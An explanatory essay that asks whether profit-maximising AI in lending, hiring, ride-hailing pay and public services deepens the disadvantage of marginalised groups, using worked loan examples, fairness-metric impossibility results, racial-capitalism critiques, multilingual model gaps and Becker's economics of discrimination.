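# Profit as the Goal of AI: Whether It Reinforces Marginalisation, and Fairness as an Alternative Goal

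## What an AI system's goal is, and what fairness and marginalisation mean

An AI system that learns from data needs an objective, a quantity that its builders set it to maximise or minimise. In a company that quantity is usually profit, or something that tracks profit, such as cost, clicks or loan repayment. Banks, employers and advertising platforms use such systems to decide who gets a loan, an interview or a particular advertisement. Some researchers hold that a commercial objective deepens the disadvantage of groups that already have less. Others hold that pursuing profit gives a firm good reason to drop its prejudices, and that an algorithm can help it do so. Some proposals would add a fairness requirement to the objective, while others would replace profit altogether.

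### From a business aim to a decision rule

A computer cannot directly maximise "doing well as a bank". *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) describes how such an aim is narrowed to something a computer can work on. The bank chooses an outcome to predict, called the target, which in lending is normally whether the applicant will repay. A model built from the records of past customers then gives each new applicant a score that estimates the chance of repayment. The bank assigns a gain or a loss to each combination of decision and outcome, and approves everyone whose score is above a threshold.

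A bank that maximises profit lends to everyone whose chance of repaying is above a certain threshold and to nobody below it. If a repaid loan earns *g* and a default loses *l*, a loan to someone whose chance of repaying is *p* earns *pg* − (1 − *p*)*l* on average. This is positive whenever *p* is greater than *l*/(*g* + *l*), so that is the threshold. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality*, gives the matching rule for hiring, where the employer hires every candidate whose expected contribution to profit exceeds the wage.

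This calculation leaves out a good deal. The bank knows whether past borrowers repaid, but it cannot know whether the people it refused would have. Mitchell and colleagues also point out that the usual calculation treats every wrongful refusal as equally bad, although being refused a loan for a degree may change someone's life and being refused one for a holiday home probably will not. A yes-or-no decision also excludes other offers the bank could make, such as a longer loan at lower interest.

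The target is often a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) gives the example of "creditworthiness", a vague quality that a bank can turn into the probability of a missed payment. Usually several proxies look reasonable, and nobody can check them against the ideal target, because it cannot be observed. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) warns that the results of an evaluation against a single proxy can depend heavily on which proxy the evaluator chose.

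Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, give an unusually detailed account of how a company makes this choice. One of them spent six months inside the data science team of a large American firm. A subsidiary sold car dealers "leads", the details of people with poor credit who wanted to finance a car. Managers wanted the dealers to keep buying, so they asked for better leads. The staff decided that a good lead was a person whom a given dealer would finance. Few dealers shared their decisions, however, so the team fell back on credit scores, which it had for only about a tenth of its leads, and only as ranges. Market analysis and conventional wisdom at the company suggested that 500 was the dividing line, so the team tried to predict whether a person's score was above 500. For people near that line, the models did little better than chance, and the company halted the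 project.

The staff had turned the goal of keeping customers into a question about a number, mainly because of what data they had. Passi and Barocas found that people doing this work rarely weigh ethical considerations explicitly, yet the choice of target can determine how different groups fare. An employer might define a good worker as one who is rarely late. As *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) explains, that definition counts against people with an immigrant background if they are poorer on average and live further from work, even where they do the job better. Mismeasurement is harder to notice. If police forces use arrests as a proxy for crime, their model will predict arrests, and testing it on more arrest records cannot reveal the mistake.

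### A lender with two groups of applicants

In an invented example, a lender has 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B. Each applicant has either a 95% or an 85% chance of repaying, and the lender's score gives that chance correctly. The lender earns 10 on a repaid loan and loses 90 on a default, so it breaks even at a repayment chance of 90%. On average, it earns 5 on a loan to someone at 95% (9.5 minus 4.5) and loses 5 on a loan to someone at 85% (8.5 minus 13.5).

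| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with a 95% chance of repaying | 60 | 30 |
| Applicants with an 85% chance of repaying | 40 | 70 |
| Expected repayers among all 100 applicants | 91 | 88 |
| Loans under the profit rule | 60 | 30 |
| Expected profit | 300 | 150 |

The profit rule approves everyone with a 95% chance of repaying and refuses everyone with an 85% chance. It earns 450, the most any rule based on these scores can earn. The lender never looks at an applicant's group, and two people with the same chance of repaying always get the same answer, but Group B still gets half as many loans.

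### Marginalisation and discrimination

Marginalisation means pushing a group into a position with less power, fewer resources or less voice than others. A single unfair refusal does not amount to that. *Relative notions of fairness*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning, moves from one hiring manager's prejudice to barriers that keep a group out of a whole occupation, and then to traits such as race and gender, which have limited people's access to work, schooling, credit and housing all at once. An employer who turned away left-handed people would be acting arbitrarily, but handedness does not determine people's standing in society as race has. That disadvantage has lasted across generations, because children born into families that lacked resources and opportunities start with less themselves.

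The law uses a narrower idea, the protected group, defined by a trait on which it forbids discrimination. In the United States these traits include race, sex, religion and disability. Most technical papers refer to protected or "sensitive" traits, while *The Fairness Field Guide* uses "marginalised". The terms overlap but are not equivalent, since a ban on sex discrimination covers men as well as women.

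The loan figures don't explain why group B has only 30 strong applicants. The reason might be low wages or earlier refusals of credit. As the same textbook stresses in *A broader view of discrimination*, companies adopt machine learning in societies that already discriminate. Even a perfectly accurate score will reflect the results of that history.

Economists divide discrimination into two kinds according to whether it costs the discriminator money. Taste-based discrimination, which Gary Becker modelled in 1957, means treating a group worse at a cost to one's own profit. A lender who dislikes group B and turns away some of its 95% applicants gives up 5 on each of them. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) sets out the main theoretical objection to Becker's model, which came from Kenneth Arrow: in a competitive market, unprejudiced employers should eventually take over,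 so the model does not easily explain why discrimination lasts.

Statistical discrimination, which Edmund Phelps modelled in 1972, means treating a group differently because membership helps to predict something that affects profit. Suppose the lender could not tell strong applicants from weak ones and knew only which group each person came from. Group A's repayment rate of 91% is just above the break-even point, and group B's 88% is just below it. The most profitable rule would be to lend to everyone in A and nobody in B. Thirty people in B with a 95% chance of repaying would be refused loans, while forty people in A with an 85% chance would get them. This could happen even if the lender disliked nobody, and the rule would not put the lender at a competitive disadvantage.

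Deleting group membership from the data is a weak remedy because other features can carry the same information. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) lists ZIP codes, surnames and occupations among these neutral-looking features. Researchers call them "proxies" too, though they stand in for a group rather than a goal. A model with enough of them can reconstruct group membership without being designed to.

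With accurate individual scores, the lender in the example practises neither kind of discrimination. Its rule may still raise the question of disparate impact, the legal idea that a neutral rule can be unlawful if it burdens a protected group without sufficient need. The scope of this idea in American law has been shifting. In a typical dispute, a challenger shows that the rule falls more heavily on one group, and the firm answers that it needs the rule, a defence for which Kasy gives the American phrase "business necessity". A common measure of the burden is the 80 percent rule, which compares the groups' rates of favourable decisions. Group B's approval rate is 50 percent of group A's, well below the 80 percent threshold.

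It is harder to judge whether a business needs the target that produces a gap between groups. Passi and Barocas describe a disparate impact as avoidable when a different target would have served the business at least as well with a smaller gap. In lending, some argue that if the groups really differ in creditworthiness, a model that narrows the gap but predicts less accurately fails the "business objective", so the lender may decline it. On that argument, whether the gap counts as necessary depends heavily on who defined the objective and how.

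### Three measures of fairness

Researchers have proposed dozens of statistical definitions of fairness. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan reduce these to three basic ideas in *Classification*, another chapter of their textbook. For a yes-or-no decision, the ideas are roughly as follows.

Demographic parity means equal rates of favourable decisions across groups. The profit rule fails it because it approves 60% of group A and 30% of group B. Parity appeals to people who think all groups have an equal claim to loans, or who distrust the repayment data. But a company could satisfy parity while choosing people carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. The carelessly chosen people would then do badly and leave their group with a poor record.

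Predictive parity means that the people selected from each group have the same average outcome. The profit rule meets it because 95% of approved borrowers in each group repay. This measure is closely tied to profit. If the lender approved all 100 applicants from group A but only the strong ones from B, 91% of its borrowers in A would repay, compared with 95% in B, and the difference would show that it was losing money to favour A. Kasy objects that a measure built this way protects the lender's interests more than the applicants', and this criticism leads him to a different goal.

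Error rates are equal when deserving people are equally likely to be refused in every group, and undeserving people equally likely to be accepted. Of the 91 people in group A who would repay, the profit rule approves 57, or about 63%. Of the 88 in group B, it approves 28.5 on average, or about 32%, so a person in B who would have repaid is far more likely to be refused. The rule also makes more mistakes in favour of applicants from A, approving a third of the group's eventual defaulters but only an eighth of B's. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that equal error rates are closer to the view of the people judged, who know how they would have behaved, while predictive parity suits the lender, who knows only the score when deciding. However, equal error rates are only as useful as the target they are measured against, and they achieve little if the records of who repaid are skewed.

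All of these measures depend on the decision rule as well as the score, as *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) emphasises for credit scoring. Suppose the applicants and their scores stayed the same, but a default cost the lender 40 instead of 90. The break-even point would drop to 80%, and the lender would approve all 200 applicants. Demographic parity would hold, and equal error rates would hold trivially, but predictive parity would fail, at 91% against 88%.

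### Why the measures conflict

The conflict between these measures became famous through COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were labelled high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants who did not. Northpointe, the developer, replied that among defendants labelled high-risk, about the same share of Black and white defendants reoffended. Both sets of figures were correct, but ProPublica had measured error rates and Northpointe had measured predictive parity.

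Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that when groups' base rates differ (the base rate is the share of a group that reoffends or, in the loan case, repays), an imperfect tool that satisfies predictive parity cannot also have equal error rates of both kinds. In the Florida data behind the dispute, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants had reoffended. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves. They required that a score of 95% mean a 95% chance of repaying in each group, that people who repay have the same average score in each group, and that people who default also have the same average score in each group. All three conditions can be met only if the base rates are equal or the prediction is perfect. This holds whether a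 machine or a person assigns the scores.

The lender's figures show why. If it approved 63% of eventual repayers in both groups, and 95% of its borrowers in each group repaid, it would lend to 57 repayers and 3 defaulters in group A, and to about 55 repayers and about 3 defaulters in group B. But group A has 9 defaulters in all and group B has 12, so a defaulter's chance of getting a loan would be about 33% in A and 24% in B. Making those chances equal would break one of the other two equalities. Demographic parity leads to a similar conflict. If repayers had the same chance of approval in both groups, and defaulters did too, the group with more repayers would get more loans, unless the lender gave repayers and defaulters identical chances, which it could do by drawing lots.

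*The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) gives a stricter version for scores, in which no useful but imperfect score can fully satisfy even two of the three basic ideas when the groups' base rates differ. It also proves that passing any finite list of such tests does not certify a system as fair, because whenever the groups' data differ, some further test will show a difference.

These theorems rule out exact equality, but they do not by themselves explain a gap as wide as 63% against 32%, because the base rates in the loan example are only three points apart. The gap arises because the break-even point happens to fall between the two kinds of applicant. The lender could come close to satisfying all three measures by refusing half of group A's strong applicants, though this would leave nobody in group B better off. The lender would then approve 30 people in each group, 95% of them would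 repay, and the share of eventual repayers with a loan would be about 31% in group A and 32% in group B.

Better prediction is a more attractive way to ease the conflict. In *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, Elzayn and Goldin (2026) show that for scores that are right on average, a suitably weighted sum of the violations of the conditions Kleinberg and his co-authors studied equals the score's average squared error multiplied by a measure of how differently the groups are spread between the two outcomes. A more accurate score reduces this total, while an adjustment that leaves accuracy unchanged only moves unfairness from one measure to another. Because a bias against a group can cancel a bias in its favour, a small total does not guarantee that each violation is small.

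The theorems also treat people's behaviour as fixed. In *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, Penn and Patty (2026) assume instead that it responds to the consequences of a decision, such as the size of a fine or a benefit. An institution could then set those consequences so that both groups behave alike, and predictive parity and equal error rates could both hold. But the same decision may have to carry different consequences for members of different groups, which many people would call unfair in itself.

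Mathematics is therefore not enough to determine the lender's goal, and researchers disagree about which to choose. Those who blame the profit objective for reproducing marginalisation see group B's 30 loans as the predictable result of maximising money in an unequal society, whereas defenders of profit-seeking algorithms compare the 30 loans with what a prejudiced or poorly informed loan officer would have granted. Some reformers would keep the commercial goal and add a fairness constraint, a limit on group differences that the system must respect. Others would have the system maximise people's welfare, with extra weight for those who have least. Some people care less about which goal is chosen than about who chooses it, and want the public to have a say. Much of the disagreement depends on matters of fact. It is not obvious whether the profit goal creates group differences or mostly passes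 on existing ones, what a fairness constraint costs and who pays, whether it benefits the people it is meant for, or what would lead a company to adopt one.

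## The case that pursuing profit reproduces marginalisation

In the loan example, group B had only 30 strong applicants before the lender made any decision. Thinkers in one tradition explain this shortage by arguing that businesses helped create the disadvantage of groups like B and still make money from it. On this view, an AI system that maximises profit will tend to deepen the disadvantage even if nobody involved is prejudiced.

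### Racial capitalism and AI

The tradition takes its main idea, racial capitalism, from the political theorist Cedric Robinson. In *Black Marxism* (1983), he argued that Europeans ranked one another by region, language and religion before capitalism, and that capitalism hardened such distinctions into racial ones, which then helped to justify paying some people less, or nothing. Many Marxists had instead expected capitalism to wear away old distinctions between peoples, because an employer who wants cheap labour has no reason to care where a worker comes from.

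*Exploiting the Margin* (Colón Vargas, 2024) applies this idea to AI. Its historical examples come mainly from the United States, where landowners profited first from slavery and then from sharecropping, and colonists used foreclosure to take land from Indigenous people who did not know how colonial lending worked. This history does not fit well with Becker's model, in which discrimination costs the employer money. If a racial hierarchy keeps wages low or land cheap, a firm gains from it, and competition gives the firm no reason to stop.

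Colón Vargas names three ways AI harms marginalised groups. The "labor tax" is the pay that workers lose when companies build AI on cheap labour. He extends it to people who aren't paid when companies use their data, such as the models whose photographs the design firm Icons8 used to train a generator of artificial profile pictures. The "time surcharge" is the time people spend dealing with systems that make mistakes about them. He cites a 2019 test by an American government agency, in which facial recognition algorithms produced more false matches for Asian, African American and Native American faces than for white ones. The "wellbeing toll" is damage to health and family life, as when content moderators watch traumatic material for low wages.

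In *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018), Safiya Noble described how Google searches for "black girls" had returned pornography near the top of the results, which she blamed on a search business that depends on advertising. Ruha Benjamin argued in *Race After Technology* (2019) that new technologies can reproduce old discrimination while looking more neutral than the people they replace.

Some of Colón Vargas's examples have little to do with profit-maximising AI. Uber and Lyft agreed in 2023 to pay $328 million after New York's attorney general accused them of charging drivers for taxes and fees that passengers should have paid, but a company can overcharge its drivers without AI. The FBI, a government agency, wrongly suspected Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer and convert to Islam, of involvement in the 2004 Madrid train bombing because it had mismatched a fingerprint.

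The general argument contains several causal claims, and some could be true while others are false. Companies may poorly serve people who have little to spend, and may push costs onto workers who cannot easily refuse. Vendors may profit from the surveillance of poor people, and commercial values may steer research away from the needs of marginalised groups.

### Customers with little to spend

A company that seeks profit will improve its product first for the customers whose spending justifies the expense. Language is a good test of this, because speakers of Yoruba or Amharic have much less money on average than speakers of English.

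*AfroBench* (Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues, 2023) tested language models on 15 kinds of task in 64 African languages. In a comparison of English with 14 of these languages, GPT-4o, then a leading commercial model, scored more than 25 points lower in the African languages. The gap was over 40 points for Gemma 2, a model that anyone can download.

The best models have since improved a great deal. *Multilingual support*, a documentation page for Anthropic's Claude models, gives each model's score in other languages on a multiple-choice knowledge test as a percentage of its score in English. The table compares the figures from late 2026 with Anthropic's figures for earlier models. The comparison is only rough because Anthropic used a different version of the test each time.

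| Language | Opus 4.1 (earlier, large) | Haiku 4.5 (earlier, small) | Fable 5.2 (current, large) | Haiku 5.5 (current, small) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 98.1% | 96.4% | 99.8% | 98.1% |
| Swahili | 89.8% | 78.3% | 99.2% | 94.0% |
| Yoruba | 80.3% | 52.7% | 98.5% | 87.0% |

On this test, Yoruba speakers who can afford the top model now get almost the same service as English speakers using it, but those who rely on the cheapest model still get noticeably worse service than its English-speaking users.

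Multiple-choice tests may also overstate how well a model handles a language. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) found that, across six versions of leading open models, scores on one such test did not rise with users' ratings. The scores mostly followed performance on a test of factual knowledge in English. They then had models translate a passage into other languages and back, and measured how much of the meaning survived. Leading open models scored above 88 for languages with plenty of online text and below 50 for languages with little, where any score under 80 means the translation needs a human check. The round-trip scores closely matched users' ratings, though the researchers could check this only in seven widely spoken languages, such as French and Korean.

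A model can also handle a language well but know little about the places where people speak it. In *NaijaFacts*, Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026) asked eight models 100 questions, mostly about official statistics such as the fertility rate. They asked each question about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States, in English and in four languages spoken in Nigeria. In English, the models answered about half the British and American questions correctly but only 20% of the Nigerian ones. Switching from English to Yoruba lowered accuracy on the Nigerian questions by another 9 points. Letting the models answer Yoruba questions in English recovered less than 2 of those points, so in most cases the models lacked the fact. Of the 100 Nigerian answers, 81 come from a single survey report, so the test covers fewer than 100 independent facts.

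Pricing adds to the disadvantage because AI companies usually charge developers by the token, a piece of text that may be a whole word or only a few letters. The tokeniser, the program that splits the text, keeps strings that were common in its training data whole and breaks rare ones into many pieces. In *The African Language Tax*, Somide (2026) measured tokens per word in 20 African languages, using texts with the same meaning. With GPT-5's tokeniser, the typical African language needed 1.88 times as many tokens per word as English. Amharic needed 7.4 times as many, and Bambara in the N'Ko script 8.92 times. More tokens also mean slower answers and less room for the conversation within the model's token limit.

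Somide reads these ratios as the extra cost of saying the same thing, which is not quite right, because they compare tokens per word and some languages, such as Zulu, express in one word what takes several in English. Suppose a sentence takes 10 words and 25 tokens in Zulu, and 15 words and 18 tokens in English. Zulu then uses about 2.1 times as many tokens per word, but the whole sentence costs only about 1.4 times as much. A uniform price per token still costs some groups more than others, which resembles the gap in the loan example.

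Languages that need more tokens also tend to get worse answers. In *The Token Tax*, Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on five subjects in 16 African languages, and could count tokens for ten of the models. For each of these ten models, accuracy in every subject tended to be lower in languages that needed more tokens per word, although only 12 of the 50 results remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. They warn that the same languages also have less training text, and that their data cannot separate the two effects.

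This scarcity of text is the main alternative to purchasing power as an explanation. *AfroBench* found that performance varied with the amount of text available in a language, and the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) describes a similar pattern. Odunayo Ogundepo, who helped create *AfroBench*, gave both explanations in an interview for *How AI's Failure on Linguistic Diversity is Deepening Global Inequality* (O'Sullivan, 2025): models learn from the web, which holds little text in most African languages, and companies concentrate on profitable markets. Companies may also see less urgency because many Africans already speak English, French or Portuguese.

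Two results from Afolabi and colleagues favour scarcity of text as the explanation. Speakers of Nigerian Pidgin and Yoruba live in the same country, and their incomes probably differ far less than their languages do. Yet the models lost under 3 points of accuracy when questioned in Pidgin and 9 when questioned in Yoruba, apparently because Pidgin is close to English. When the researchers extended their English questions to all 54 African countries, the best model answered 98% correctly on politics and 96% on culture, but only 26% on statistics. A company that had neglected Africans because they were poor customers would probably have left larger gaps in politics and culture too.

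But the amount of text depends partly on money. A company can pay people to write, record and translate, and it has more reason to do so when the speakers can spend enough to cover the cost. Purchasing power may therefore be a better explanation of why a gap persists than of how it arose. The progress in Yoruba counts against a stronger version of the claim, because a commercial company achieved it.

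### Workers who carry the costs

People label the examples that AI systems learn from, and they screen out violent or sexual material. Colón Vargas cites an investigation by Adrienne Williams, Milagros Miceli and Timnit Gebru, who reported in 2022 that some labellers earned as little as $1.77 per task. He also cites a 2023 report in *Time* that OpenAI had used Kenyan workers paid less than $2 an hour to make ChatGPT less toxic.

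The hourly figure is more informative, since pay per task means little unless one knows how long the task takes. Both reports cover particular employers a few years ago, so they cannot establish what data workers earn now. It is also unclear what wage to compare these figures with. A defender of the companies could say that the jobs pay as well as others nearby. Critics would answer that the companies profit from the lack of better jobs nearby. The psychological harm is harder to defend, because moderators may live with it long after their contracts end.

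Ride-hailing offers better data, because a platform's software sets drivers' pay directly. In Britain, Uber used to take a fixed share of each fare, most recently 25%. In early 2023 it began introducing "dynamic" pricing, which calculates the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) analyses 1.5 million trips by 258 British drivers, who obtained their records from Uber under data protection law.

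Uber pays drivers from the moment they accept a trip but not while they wait for one. Average hourly pay, including waiting time, fell from £22.20 in the year before dynamic pricing to £19.06 in the year after, adjusted for inflation and before costs such as fuel. Under Uber's definition of working time, which excludes waiting, it fell only from £37.01 to £35.91. Of the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more.

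Uber's average share of the fare stayed at 25%, as the company had said, but the median rose to 29%. The company tended to take more from expensive trips, sometimes over half the fare, while on some other trips it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. For each hour a driver spent on trips, Uber kept £11.70 before its other costs, up 38% from £8.47. Part of that increase may be inflation, because Binns and colleagues adjusted the pay figures for it but apparently not these.

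Drivers also found it harder to judge which trips were worth taking. The researchers trained a model to predict the pay for a trip from more than 60 details, including its length and the time of day. A model built on 2021 data explained about 84% of the variation in pay in 2022. One built on 2022 data predicted 2023 pay far less accurately than guessing the average. Models built on 2023 data predicted 2024 pay well, so drivers may be able to relearn the pattern. The legal scholar Veena Dubal calls this "algorithmic gamblification", because workers can no longer tell from experience what a job will pay.

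An extra driver waiting for work costs Uber almost nothing and helps passengers get a car quickly, while the driver pays for fuel and loses the time. In most months after the start of 2023, the drivers spent longer waiting than carrying passengers. This fits the claim that a company will shift costs onto people who cannot easily refuse them. But the drivers had volunteered their records through a campaigning organisation and may have been unhappier with Uber than most. The number of drivers and the demand for trips were also changing, and Binns and colleagues say they cannot isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay. They also do not compare drivers by race or migration status, so their results support the claim about workers in a weak position more than the claim about race.

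### Surveillance as a market

Colón Vargas argues that governments' wish to monitor and control people creates a lucrative market for facial recognition and similar systems, at the expense of already marginalised groups. He offers no sales figures or contracts, so this is the least documented of the claims.

A critic would have to show that vendors cause more surveillance of poor people than public agencies would otherwise have carried out, or that they make that surveillance worse. Evidence of sales would not be enough, because companies sell governments all kinds of things. Vendors could plausibly make surveillance worse because their customer is the police force, not the person a system wrongly identifies, so they lose little if that person spends months clearing his name. However, a police force that wrote its own software could be just as slow to correct its errors.

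### Commercial values in research

Research determines which systems companies can build later. Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, examined the 100 most-cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of each, and marked every sentence that presented a quality of the work as desirable. They started with a few ethical principles from earlier literature and added values as they found them, ending with 59 values and more than 3,500 marked sentences. Two people separately coded 40% of the papers and agreed on 87% of decisions about individual sentences, but only moderately on which values a whole paper contained.

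Performance appeared as a value in 96% of the papers, the ability to generalise in 89% and efficiency in 84%. None mentioned justice, autonomy or respect for persons. About two-thirds mentioned no social need, 15% gave some explanation of how the work would meet one, and only two papers mentioned possible harm. Over the same decade, the share of papers with an author from a company rose from 24% to 55%, and the share with an author from one of the largest technology companies rose from 13% to 47%.

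Birhane and colleagues argue that even technical-sounding values favour those who already have power. In the papers they studied, performance usually meant average accuracy, with every case counting equally, so a model could do well while failing a small group. Efficiency usually meant the ability to train larger models on more data, and none of the papers presented evidence that efficiency could help communities with few resources.

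The study documents priorities and corporate ties but does not establish that the ties caused the priorities. Academics valued novelty and measurable results long before technology companies joined them, and a university scientist seeking citations might write much the same paper as a company employee. A stronger test would compare papers on the same topics with and without corporate backing. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) extends the analysis to more of computer science but leaves the connection with funding to future work. Birhane and colleagues also deliberately chose influential papers, the newest of which are now seven years old. NeurIPS began asking authors about the broader impact of their work in 2020, so the near-total silence about harm may not have lasted.

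### Harm by public bodies

Another weakness is that writers chose most of the critics' cases because something had gone wrong, so the cases cannot show how often profit-seeking systems fail or whether other systems fail less. Finding out would require comparing similar systems with different goals, and some studies of advertising, health care and lending come closer to doing this. A cruder comparison is between companies' algorithms and those used by governments, which have no shareholders.

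The best-known case is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Between about 2005 and 2019, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered many to repay years of benefits. From 2013 it used a risk model to help choose which claims officials would examine, and the model's inputs included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The country's data protection authority later ruled this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

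Much of the damage came from officials and rules. Officials demanded back the whole benefit over small paperwork errors, and families went into debt or lost their homes. A more accurate model would have flagged fewer innocent parents, but it would not have made the officials more lenient.

Critics of profit can reply that governments often buy systems from private vendors and adopt business goals of their own when they try to cut costs. Colón Vargas writes of a "relentless pursuit of efficiency" in automated social services. The Dutch case partly supports him. According to Amnesty International's investigation, the government expected the fraud checks to recover enough money to pay for themselves, which gave officials a reason to reclaim as much as possible whether or not the parents had done anything wrong. A debt collector working on commission would have a similar incentive. But politicians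 were demanding a crackdown after news reports about foreign gangs who had cheated the benefits system, and no vendor's profit drove the policy.

The reply works less well for Allegheny County in Pennsylvania. Since 2016, staff who answer calls about suspected child abuse or neglect there have seen a score that estimates how likely the child is to end up in care. University researchers built the tool for the county, so no commercial vendor's sales depended on it. Colón Vargas retells a case from Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, in which a mother named Angel used public assistance to get counselling and medication for post-traumatic stress. That responsible step affected the family's score, whereas a richer parent could have bought the same treatment privately and it would not have appeared in the county's records.

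The tool can therefore mistake poverty for danger because of the data the county holds. Its target is also flawed, in the same way as arrests used as a proxy for crime. The authorities decide whether a child enters care, so a model that predicts this outcome may learn how the child-welfare system tends to decide as well as the risk to the child. Neither problem depends on anyone making a profit. Researchers have since disagreed about whether the score widens or narrows the gap between Black and white families. The alternative to the score is a staff member's judgement, which may be prejudiced and less informed.

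A defender of the theory of racial capitalism could still say that public agencies belong to a capitalist society and treat poor people accordingly, whoever writes the software. That may be true, but it makes the theory much harder to test, because harm by a company and harm by a government would both count as evidence for it. It also weakens the case for blaming an AI system's commercial objective in particular, since the same society would shape a system with a different objective.

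The Dutch parents and the British drivers had low incomes, could not see how the system had reached its decision, and had few ways to challenge it. The institution also lost little when it treated them badly. Profit can give an organisation a reason to exploit people in that position and, judging by the Uber figures, it sometimes does. But a public agency under pressure to save money or look tough can do comparable damage, and Colón Vargas himself notes that ordinary bureaucracies imposed a "time surcharge" long before AI. Removing profit from the objective would therefore not by itself protect these people.

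## The case that profit-seeking algorithms can reduce discrimination

The economist Gary Becker and the theorists of racial capitalism drew opposite conclusions about profit. In Becker's model, prejudice costs a firm money, so a firm that sought only profit would have no reason to act on it. If the model is right, an algorithm built to maximise profit could treat marginalised groups better than a prejudiced manager does.

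### Becker's argument

Suppose workers from groups A and B are equally productive, and each adds 100 a day to an employer's revenue. Most employers dislike hiring from group B, so its members can find work only at 80 a day, while members of A earn 95. An employer without prejudice makes 20 a day from a worker in B and 5 from a worker in A, so he hires from B. Other employers who care more about money than about whom they employ do the same. As they compete for these workers, B's wage rises until hiring them is no more profitable than hiring from A. An employer who still refuses to hire from B has higher costs than his rivals and may lose business to them.

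In *Discrimination, Economic*, an encyclopaedia article from the 1960s, Becker measured prejudice by the money a person will give up to satisfy it. An employer who pays 95 a day for a worker from group A, when an equally good worker from group B would accept 80, gives up 15 a day. How much group B loses depends on its size and on how many employers have little prejudice, not only on the average level of prejudice. If B is small and enough employers have little prejudice, those employers can hire everyone in it, and the hostility of the rest hardly matters. If B is large, some of its members must work for prejudiced employers, who will hire them only at a low wage.

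The article also reports Becker's argument against the idea that employers exploit minorities: employers need power over the labour market to hold wages below what workers produce, and he thought most markets were too competitive for that. He blamed governments for some of the worst economic discrimination, and noted that people in the United States and South Africa had asked their governments to protect them from minority competitors. Both accounts could be right about parts of the same history, because landowners and employers can profit from a hierarchy that the law enforces, even if open competition would have weakened it.

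In his objection, Kenneth Arrow assumed that competition would eventually end discrimination in Becker's model. Becker (1993) called this impression "erroneous" in his *Nobel Lecture*. Prejudiced employers can survive if there are too few unprejudiced ones, or if unprejudiced firms cannot expand without losing efficiency. He also thought that customers and fellow employees were far more important sources of discrimination than employers.

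An algorithm could reduce some of the discrimination that Becker expected competition to reduce. A loan officer who turns away a strong applicant from group B loses the bank's money, not his own, and the bank may never find out, because it has no record of how the applicant would have repaid. A model trained to predict repayment has no dislike of group B, so the bank can use it to remove the officer's prejudice from lending decisions without waiting for pressure from competitors.

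*An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) explains how a model can learn the reverse of a past prejudice. Suppose judges release Black defendants before trial only when they look especially reliable. The Black defendants they release will then return to court more often than the white ones, and a model trained on these records will learn that Black defendants are the safer group. In 2019 Rambachan and Jonathan Roth proved that this reversal can happen under fairly general conditions. The judges must see things that the data leave out, and the records must contain results only for people whom the judges released. The model must also be trained to predict what defendants did, because a model trained to predict whom the judges released would copy the judges' decisions.

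### The profit test and the problem of averages

Studies of mortgage lending have usually compared approval rates for Black and white applicants with similar incomes and credit histories. Becker thought researchers should compare the profits on the loans banks had made. A bank that accepts barely profitable white applicants but refuses equally profitable Black ones should earn more, on average, from its Black borrowers.

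The reasoning is about marginal cases, the people who only just meet the threshold, but most data show only averages. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) gives a hypothetical example from policing. Some white drivers have a 1% chance of carrying contraband and the others a 75% chance, while for Black drivers the chances are 1% and 50%. Officers search anyone whose chance is at least 10%. Their searches succeed 75% of the time with white drivers and 50% with Black drivers, so they seem to apply a lower threshold to Black drivers even though they apply the same one to everyone.

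The same thing can happen to the lender that earns 10 on a repaid loan and loses 90 on a default. Suppose its applicants now have a 98%, 94% or 92% chance of repaying, so loans to them earn 8, 4 or 2 on average. Group A has 50 applicants at 98% and 50 at 92%. Group B has 10 at 98%, 50 at 94% and 40 at 92%. The lender approves everyone in group A. The table compares the results if it also approves everyone in group B with the results if it refuses B's 92% applicants out of prejudice.

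| | Group A | Group B, same bar | Group B, higher bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| Average profit per loan | 5 | 3.6 | 4.7 |
| Profit on a marginal loan | 2 | 2 | 4 |

If the lender applies the same bar to both groups, B's lower average makes it look generous to B. If it sets a higher bar for B, B's average is still below A's, so the lender still looks generous even though it has turned away 40 profitable customers. The double standard is visible only in the marginal loans, the ones that just clear each group's bar.

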